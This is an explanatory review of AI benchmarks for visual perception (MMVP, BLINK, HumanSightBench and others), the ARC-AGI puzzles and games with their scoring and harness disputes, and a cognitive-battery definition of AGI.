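Most multimodal models use an encoder to turn the image into vectors for the language model. Many use CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. The caption "a dog on a lawn" fits a photograph whichever way the dog is facing, so this training may do little to make CLIP record the direction.

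To find visual details that CLIP misses, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of images to which CLIP gave almost the same vector but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, gave clearly different ones. They wrote questions about the differences in 150 pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" Their benchmark, MMVP, gives credit for a pair only if the model answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25%.

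People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of the pairs if their mistakes were independent. GPT-4V scored more than 50 points lower, though it and Google's Gemini were the only models that did better than guessing. Tong and colleagues chose the pairs to confuse CLIP, so models built on CLIP were likely to struggle. OpenAI has not said which encoder GPT-4V uses.

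*BLINK*, by Fu, Hu and colleagues, turns 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. One type asks which of two marked points is closer to the camera. Another marks a point in one photograph and asks which of four points in a second photograph shows the same spot. People scored 95.7% and GPT-4V scored 51.3%, compared with 38.1% for guessing. In a sample of 140 of GPT-4V's errors, 20% came from misjudging where the markers were, so the question format caused some of its errors.

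GPT-4o reached 59.0%. Its score rose from 37% to 72% on matching points and from 30% to 86% on picking out the real photograph among generated ones, but fell from 61% to 52% on counting.

Fu and colleagues also replaced each image with a detailed caption and gave the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. The model scored 47% on MMMU but did no better than guessing on BLINK. Specialised vision programs did far better than GPT-4V, scoring 98% on judging depth and 97% on matching points. Existing methods could therefore extract the necessary information from the images.

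Multimodal models have since closed most of the gap. Wizwand's leaderboard *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4% in January 2026 and GPT-5 at 66.5%, both on the validation half of the questions. Fu and colleagues drew many of the images from older public datasets, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The simplest test images are in *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Its seven tasks include counting how often two lines cross, naming the letter inside a red oval, and counting the rows and columns of a grid. GPT-4o averaged 50.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four leading models tested, averaged 77.8%. Random guessing would average 24%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test any. That assumption seems safe for counting five circles, but less so for judging whether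 two circles touch when their edges only just meet.

The models did worst when shapes were close together or overlapping. Claude 3 Sonnet counted circles correctly in 30% of images when the circles overlapped and in 96% when they were separate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 41% to 66%. The models evidently understood the question, and some could count well when the shapes did not touch.

An early version of the paper compared the models' vision at best to that of a short-sighted person and at worst to that of a blind person making educated guesses. Willison (2024) disliked the title and this framing. Short sight is the better comparison, because the models did better when the shapes were farther apart and a blind guesser would not.

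### Comparisons with children

BabyVision, one of two benchmarks from January 2026 that compare models with children, has 388 questions on skills such as following a tangled line, finding the shadow that matches a figure and counting the blocks in a stack. Chen and colleagues also gave the whole test to 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, far below the adults but well above GPT-5.2 (34.4%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (14.2%). The adults made no mistakes on counting blocks, while no model scored above 21.2%.

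The children took a version with only 20 questions. Chen and colleagues recruited 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school population, and gave each group 45 minutes. Most of the models scored below the average 3-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the 3-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the 6-year-olds. That gap is only about four questions, so the result is too rough to assign a model a visual "age".

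*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests visual perception with 500 questions across ten tasks, including reading clocks, assembling jigsaws and tracing paths. Three children aged 6 and 7 averaged 95.3%, while GPT-5 scored 67.3% and GPT-4o scored 40.1%. Three children are enough to show that a child can do the tasks, but too few to show how much children vary. GPT-5 was weakest at visual tracking, where it scored 48% and the children scored 96%.

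Wang and colleagues conclude from evidence on open models that making models larger does little for basic perception. For instance, versions of Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters scored 34.3%, 38.6% and 36.3%. But GPT-5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o, which indicates that perception can improve a great deal from one generation to the next, whether or not size is the reason.

### HumanSightBench

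HumanSightBench, which Su and colleagues published in November 2026, is much more careful about establishing that people can answer its questions. Each of its 2,876 questions had to pass five checks:

- The wording makes clear what to look for and how to answer.
- There is only one correct answer.
- The image alone supports that answer.
- Ordinary people can find it.
- The text alone does not give it away.

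For the fourth check, three adults who had not written the question answered it independently. They had 60 seconds and could zoom in on the image but not edit it. All three had to answer correctly, except that if one made a careless mistake, the question could stay only after another independent review.

Eight models then had three attempts at each question. The score is pass@3, the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for four of the 21 abilities tested.

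| Model | Overall | Counting | Reading text content | Tracing lines | Recognising shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 63.9% | 22.9% | 42.3% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Seed-Evolving | 58.4% | 26.0% | 35.8% | 68.0% | 79.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.2% | 15.3% | 36.5% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 48.0% | 53.4% |
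| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2% | 10.7% | 16.8% | 28.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking | 32.4% | 8.4% | 27.7% | 32.0% | 38.1% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% | 44.0% | 27.9% |

This scoring is generous to the models, because a model needed only one correct attempt out of three, while all three people had to be right. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 22%, if it answered each question it solved correctly only once, to 65.6%, if it answered those questions correctly every time.

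After the five checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already saturated, which lowered the models' scores. If a model got 950 of 1,000 everyday questions right and the testers then removed 900 of those 950, its score would drop from 95% to 50% with no change in its perception. GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% is its accuracy on the questions that remained, and Su and colleagues warn against inferring an everyday error rate from it. They don't report how many questions they removed, so readers can't calculate the models' accuracy on the original set.

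Adversarial selection, the practice of choosing questions that are hard for models, can also distort rankings. Some questions survive only because the screening models happened to fail them, which puts those models at a disadvantage against others of equal ability. Su and colleagues do not name the screening models, so it is unclear how much of GPT-6 Astra's 28-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from better visual perception.

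Selection also favored people, because questions that the reviewers got wrong could be revised or thrown out. The benchmark therefore can't measure how far people outperform models on images in general. It does show that ordinary people can answer many questions that the best models can't, including about 990 that GPT-6 Astra failed three times in a row.

Counting still stands out, with GPT-6 Astra solving only 36 of the 131 counting questions. One question is how many rings in an image are the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, and in an earlier round of tests GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Su and colleagues' rules exclude questions that need extensive manual counting, so it is hard to see why this one was included. Some of the counting questions may be harder for people than the 60-second limit suggests.

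### Why models miss what people see

One explanation is that the encoder loses detail before the language model receives anything. Results on MMVP support this for models built on CLIP. Tong and colleagues sorted its questions into nine kinds of detail, and two open models that use CLIP tended to be weak on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two of the nine, colour and the state an object is in. When the researchers combined DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's in the open model LLaVA, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it followed instructions as well as before. The new score was still below the score expected from random guessing, so a better encoder was not enough on its own.

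The experiments with lines and circles point instead to the language model, which failed to use information that the encoder had kept. In the conference version of their paper, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues blamed the way models divide images into tokens. For a later revision, they took the encoders of two small open models and trained a simple classifier on their vectors. The classifier could tell whether two circles overlapped, and how often two lines crossed, with more than 99% accuracy. The full models scored between 33% and 84% on the same two tasks.

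These findings are compatible, because an encoder can lose the direction a dog is facing and still keep the gap between two circles. The classifier was also trained on thousands of examples of the exact task, and the language models presumably on far fewer.

Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers behind the circle tests, suggested in TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024) that the models might share a design flaw. Most encode the image before using the question. A person asked whether two circles touch will look at the gap between them, but an encoder that works without the question cannot give the gap extra attention.

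Chen and colleagues propose that models translate images into something like language and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this a verbalization bottleneck. If they are right, a model might do better by drawing its answer. They adapted 280 BabyVision questions for image generators, and the best generator, NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3% of them but none of the mazes. This result gives the idea little support, but the test is weak because a generator may fail for other reasons.

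Another explanation is that models report what they expect to see. Gemini 1.5 Pro counted five overlapping circles perfectly. When it miscounted more than five, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because the Olympic logo has five rings. One HumanSightBench image has a speech bubble containing the meaningless word "cirto", and four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all 12 attempts. Wang and colleagues describe models that miss the extra leg on a five-legged cat. Expectation can't explain all the errors, though. The four leading models averaged 31% on counting overlapping pentagons, worse than their 39% on circles, even though no equally famous logo is made of overlapping pentagons.

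Models may also have had too little training on tasks like these. GPT-4o's accuracy at counting a grid's rows and columns rose from 26% to 53% when each cell contained a word. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that this is because tables in real documents are rarely empty. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by giving a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 1,400 training puzzles similar to BabyVision's. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on visual tracking fell slightly. The experiment was small, and the model found the training puzzles easier than the benchmark, so the result gives little idea of what a large developer could achieve.

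### What a failure proves

Researchers have to try to fix a failure to find out whether it is a lasting limit. One obvious fix, higher image resolution, has helped little in these tests. Enlarging LLaVA's input from 224 to 336 pixels a side raised its MMVP score only from 5.5% to 6.0%. On the line and circle tasks, most models did about equally well at different image sizes. The shapes in those images were already large, though, so resolution should matter more for small print or a crowded photograph.

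Extended reasoning did not help much either. On the line and circle tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8% without it and 71.6% with it. On BabyVision, extended reasoning raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's score by about three points.

A tool that crops and enlarges part of an image should help with small details too. HumanSightBench's reviewers could zoom in, while each model received a single image, so the results don't show how a model with a cropping tool would do. Cropping seems less likely to help with overlapping circles, because they still overlap when enlarged.

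Other tools could do part of the visual processing for the model. *BLINK*'s specialised programs judge depth almost perfectly. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) describes a way to convert the output of such programs into a form that a language model can read, and tests it on six *BLINK* tasks. Where such a tool works, the system as a whole can do the task, though the model still needs the tool.

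Newer models avoid many of these failures without any such help. On *BLINK*, Gemini 3 Pro closed about four fifths of the gap between GPT-4V and people. GPT-6 Astra solved 21 of HumanSightBench's 25 line-tracing questions. OpenAI's billing rules suggest that its newer models still cut images into patches. If GPT-6 Astra does, then patches do not prevent models from tracing lines, contrary to what Wang and colleagues suggested.

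Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher, warned in 2021 about what he called underclaiming. He argued that researchers who want to counter hype often cite the failures of weak or outdated models as evidence that the whole approach is limited. He thought this damages their credibility and leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

Bowman's warning about underclaiming applies to much of this work. The title *Vision language models are blind* refers to all such models, but the paper's main experiments tested four from 2024. Wang and colleagues based their conclusion about size on open models far weaker than GPT-5. Anyone who now cites GPT-4V's 51% on *BLINK* as a limit of multimodal models is underclaiming.

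Higher scores on an old test also don't prove that a weakness has gone. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports tests of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that require evidence from several parts of an image, such as comparing two pictures or following a contour. Even models that had done well on earlier tests of simple vision failed, and on two versions of the tasks they barely beat chance. Results also depend heavily on which simple tasks the testers choose. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87% on *BLINK* but 50% on BabyVision.

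Counting is the most likely lasting weakness, since models have had trouble with it in tests from MMVP in 2024 to HumanSightBench in late 2026. But none of these experiments gave a leading model a counting tool or trained one specifically to count.

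## Tests on unfamiliar puzzles and games

Exams test stored knowledge, and perception tests depend on how well a model sees. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to leave out both. Every task has its own rule, which the test taker has to work out during the test. Models normally receive the puzzle grids as rows of numbers, so weak vision matters much less.

François Chollet created the first version of the ARC benchmark in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize, a foundation he set up with Mike Knoop, released a harder version in March 2025 and a set of games in March 2026.

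### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which describes all three versions of the test. The rules rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry.

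In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first example shows a black grid with a red line along the bottom and three blue squares above it. In the output, the squares have dropped onto the line. In the second example, the line runs down the left-hand edge and the squares have slid left to meet it, so the rule must be that blue squares move towards the red line. The first example alone would also fit a rule that blue squares fall. In the test input, the line runs across the top, and a solver who has understood the rule moves the squares up, although nothing moved up in the examples. A model receives the whole puzzle as blocks of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

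ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several steps. For instance, the squares might move only if their colour matches a key in the corner, and then change colour when they reach the line. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

### From near zero to saturation

Making language models larger hardly helped with these puzzles. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-4o scored only about 5%, although it was far more capable than that program in almost every other respect, according to Chollet's December 2024 announcement of OpenAI's o3 results. The announcement listed o3's scores as 76% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 88% with about 172 times as much computation. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 was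 a reasoning model, so the jump probably came from its reasoning training and the extra computation it used on each puzzle.

The second version stayed difficult for about a year longer. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of its private puzzles. By early 2026, IntuitionLabs listed scores of 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

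These scores may overstate how well models handle new problems. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The test puzzles then differ only in detail from those used in training. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a reasoning record in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. That is ARC's usual colour code, and the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles. But knowing the colour code doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule, so this is only weak evidence that practice explains the scores.

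Results from specialised systems are a better reason for caution. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a test on which GPT-4 had almost no success. A model that small could not summarise a contract or explain a joke. A narrow system can therefore do fairly well on a test of general learning if its developers build it for that test. A high score is much better evidence of general ability when nobody prepared the system for the puzzles.

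### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

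*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the rules of one game, BP35. Pressing left moves the player's piece one cell left unless a solid block is in the way. When gravity points up, the piece moves up if the cell above is clear. Clicking on a green support removes it.

A new player knows none of this. They might press left, see one coloured shape move, and conclude that they control that shape. If they press left again and nothing happens, they might suspect that the block beside the shape is solid. If they then click a green block above the shape, the block disappears and the shape rises into the gap, which would surprise anyone who expects things to fall. The player needs another experiment to find out whether the click or gravity moved the shape. They also have to discover what ends the level.

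Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. One person playing BP35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and gave up the idea when that didn't work. People compared the game to something they already knew in 37 of 144 successful runs (26%), and AI agents did so in 26 of 119 (22%). One agent noticed that a game resembled peg solitaire, and another recognised the electronic puzzle Lights Out.

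The games are not completely unfamiliar, although the designers tried to avoid similarities with existing ones. In five agent set-ups, models correctly identified 7% to 11% of the rules before seeing them in action, compared with 4% for people. Models may have an advantage because their training text describes far more games than any person has played.

### How a game is scored

Most benchmarks only count correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, because a player who tries everything will eventually stumble on a solution without having learned much. The score for a completed level is

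level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

Here a is the number of moves the AI system made and h is the human baseline. A system that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that needs twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. The count includes only moves that affect the game, so thinking does not lower the score. An unfinished level scores zero. To save money, testers stop a model once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level.

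The game's score is a weighted average across its levels, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so strong play on early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The squaring penalizes extra moves heavily. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so a player who matches the baseline on the first five levels but never finishes the sixth scores 15/21, or 71%. A player who finishes all six levels but takes twice the baseline number of moves on each scores 25%.

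To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten people attempting each game. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Nobody saw a game twice. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result, but found that one lucky early choice could produce a baseline that good reasoning could not match. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, switching to the median and raising the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

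### Humans at 100% and at 48%

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. It included a game only if at least two people had independently completed every level. This does not mean that any one person completed all the games or that most people would complete a given one. In the public games, people solved every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35.

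OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of these attempts that an average tester would score 48% under the rule for AI systems. This is compatible with the 100% figure, which is the share of games that somebody could finish, because the 48% is an average over everyone who tried. People who gave up lost all the points for the remaining levels. Those who finished often lost points too, because about half the people who complete a level need more moves than the median.

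An average person who really wanted to win would probably score more than 48%. Testers let people play for at least 20 minutes, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9. Many people therefore seem to have given up early. On the other hand, ARC Prize designed the private games, on which it scores leading models, to be harder for people as well.

The forum commenter momom2 called the launch comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to produce a striking result. The criticism is partly fair, because anyone who read the 100% as a typical person's score would have thought the gap was about twice as large as it was. But the typical person's score of 48% was still far above the scores of the models of March 2026.

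### The scores in 2026

At launch, the best leading model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5, which came later, did no better, with 0.43% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
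| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

The December figures are from Faisal. The two right-hand columns differ only in the harness.

### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple two-dimensional games. In July, it reported two causes in ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the move and a brief note. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

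OpenAI changed two settings. One change kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

Chollet accepted part of the argument. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report them clearly, but not software built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

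Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are valid. They come from the same model under the same scoring rule, and neither harness gives the model hints about the games. The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other companies' models when all of them have the same basic setup. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra can play with the memory its developer designed for it. For comparisons with people, the higher score seems fairer, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too.

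ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* helps clarify the role of memory by giving scores for six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. More effort generally helped, presumably because the model had to work out the same things repeatedly. But Astra did worse at low effort (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

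Astra's lower score is therefore due far more to limits in the test conditions than to limits in its ability to work out rules. But even the higher score measures only what a model learns while it still has its record of a game, not whether it would play better a month later.

### Harnesses built for the games

Software made specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can raise scores further without making the model any more general. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke team had developed the harness using three other public games, and its built-in strategies evidently suited some new games but not others.

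In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. The score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 first, had Fable 5 replay any game on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games in advance. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, and it leaves public scores off its official leaderboard.

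GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence because it comes from private games and general-purpose settings. However, OpenAI could have trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, and ARC Prize's analysis does not discuss whether it did. The private games have different rules from the public ones, which limits how much such practice could help, but both sets use the same grids and controls.

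### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, because even a model that solved a game would have to explore much more. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models generally either understand a game and play it about as efficiently as a person, or don't understand it and make no progress.

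A typical person who completes the levels would beat the median on about half of them, so Astra's 96% is well above an ordinary player's result. ARC Prize compared Astra only with the median, so the result does not show that it beats the best human players. The measure also favors a model that can think for a long time before each move. The human testers had limited time and earned their bonus for finishing games, so they had a reason to try a move and see what happened.

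People are still far cheaper than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The human testers cost $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet defines efficiency in terms of experience, not money, so the number of moves matters more by his definition.

Astra also describes the games differently from most people. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording positions as coordinates and plans as ordered lists of operations. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had already turned games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

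People succeed with only a rough idea of a game's rules more often than AI agents do. One player recorded by Liu and colleagues planned a detour knowing that an enemy followed the player's path, but not how far behind it was. Such rough descriptions appeared in half of the successful human runs but in only 14% of the successful AI runs, all of which used special harnesses. Both groups later corrected about three quarters of their mistaken conclusions about the rules (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for AI agents), though the human figure is imprecise because it is based on so few mistakes.

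### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of an AGI era based on the 99.9% score, but ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a step towards generalisation, not AGI.

The main reason is the test's narrow scope. Every game uses the same small grid and a few controls. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Much human work has none of these features. A lawyer taking on an unfamiliar kind of case must deal with unpredictable opponents and may have to decide what would count as a good result. ARC Prize had also said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard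 after the result.

The same launch paper, however, made the more specific argument that models could reason well only in areas their training had covered, and that their limited ability to handle new ones was a key reason not to call them AGI. That argument is much weaker now that a model can learn dozens of unseen games in fewer moves than most people. It could still hold for skills that take weeks to learn, or for work where nobody can say exactly when the answer is right.

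ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

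## Scoring models with human cognitive test batteries

The ARC benchmarks mainly test one ability, learning unfamiliar rules. Psychologists usually assess a person with a battery, a set of short tests of different abilities, because two people with the same total score can have very different strengths. In October 2025, a group of 33 researchers adapted this method to AI models. On their scale, where 100% means AGI as they define it, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

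### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The battery is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually also good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability.

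CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples). The middle level contains broad abilities, each made up of related narrow ones. *Intelligence across humans and machines*, for instance, lists induction, step-by-step deduction and reasoning with quantities under fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The top level is a general factor that influences all the broad abilities.

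The theory's three-part name reflects a compromise. According to *Giftedness*, John Carroll accepted a general factor, while Raymond Cattell and John Horn rejected it and kept only the broad abilities. Kevin McGrew combined the two theories in 1997. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) traces the merger to discussions between Carroll, Horn and the developers of the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests, who wanted a sounder basis for interpreting people's scores.

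Psychologists still revise the list of broad abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* says that about eight are typically used, and that storing memories and retrieving them used to count as one ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a list of 16 that includes smell, touch and movement.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

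Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. McGrew is one of the authors, and so is Gary Marcus. They left out physical abilities and settled on ten broad ones, each worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
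| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling last week's conversation | 0% | 0% |
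| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, judging rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into smaller tasks, mostly worth one to four points. The definition consists of task descriptions with examples, and does not depend on any one dataset. To judge whether a model can proofread a long document, a grader can use the examples provided or any better test available at the time. Some tasks also have benchmark thresholds. For example, a model must score more than 85% on the image collection ImageNet to pass image recognition, but that score may not be enough.

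To test induction, the researchers used two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test taker completes a pattern of shapes. They gave each puzzle once as a picture and once in words. For each format, a model earned nothing if it scored below the human median, one point if it scored between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points if it scored higher.

A zero therefore often means that a model missed a pass mark, not that it lacked the ability altogether. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning but could solve some logic puzzles. The total is the share of available points that a model earned, not a literal fraction of human intelligence.

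### GPT-4's score for vision

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for vision, saying it could neither perceive nor generate images. But OpenAI had announced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images, so the zero is right only for the text-only version that the public used until September 2023. They gave GPT-5 credit for everything it could do with images and sound.

With image input, GPT-4 would probably have earned two of GPT-5's four points for vision, raising its total to 29%, and perhaps another point or two for visual working memory. Those two vision points are for perception, and the rules award them to any model that is proficient at just one of five tasks, such as captioning photographs. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, compare the vision of the previous generation of models to a person's after a split-second look at a picture, which is long enough to describe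 the scene but not to count the objects in it. GPT-5's other two vision points are for generating images, which GPT-4 could not do, so granting it all four, for a total of 31%, would be slightly too generous.

The correction is small, but under the scoring rules a model loses many points if it cannot process images or sound. Images and sound matter for working memory and induction as well as for visual and auditory processing, so a text-only model could score at most 70%. Much of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 therefore comes from accepting more kinds of data. It gained ten points for visual and auditory processing alone, compared with six for mathematics and seven for reasoning.

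### The zero for storing memories

Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories. The grader must present some information, give the model a couple of days' or a week's worth of other experience, and then ask about it in a new session. In one task, the model reads a 3,000-word story and later has to explain the characters' motives. In another, a user asks for the Oxford comma in all future writing, and the grader checks a week later whether the model still uses it without a reminder.

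GPT-4 and GPT-5 fail because they keep nothing from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that saves notes about its users could probably pass the Oxford comma test. The rules require graders to disable external tools, such as internet search, but it is unclear whether a file of saved notes is an external tool or part of the system.

Khoja, one of the 33 researchers, and Hiscott think memory storage is the only one of the ten abilities that still needs a breakthrough. They expect that breakthrough to be about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models, and they think ordinary engineering will close the other gaps.

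### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for when a model's strength is used to make up for a weakness. Their main example is putting a very long record into a model's input because the model cannot store memories. A programmer might paste an entire codebase into each new session, so the model seems to remember the project when it is rereading it. Another example is letting a model search the internet because it cannot reliably recall facts.

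They argue that such workarounds create an illusion of generality. Rereading everything is slow and expensive, a very long input can overload the model's attention, and the method fails on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. Searching a database can supply facts but does not let a model learn from experience.

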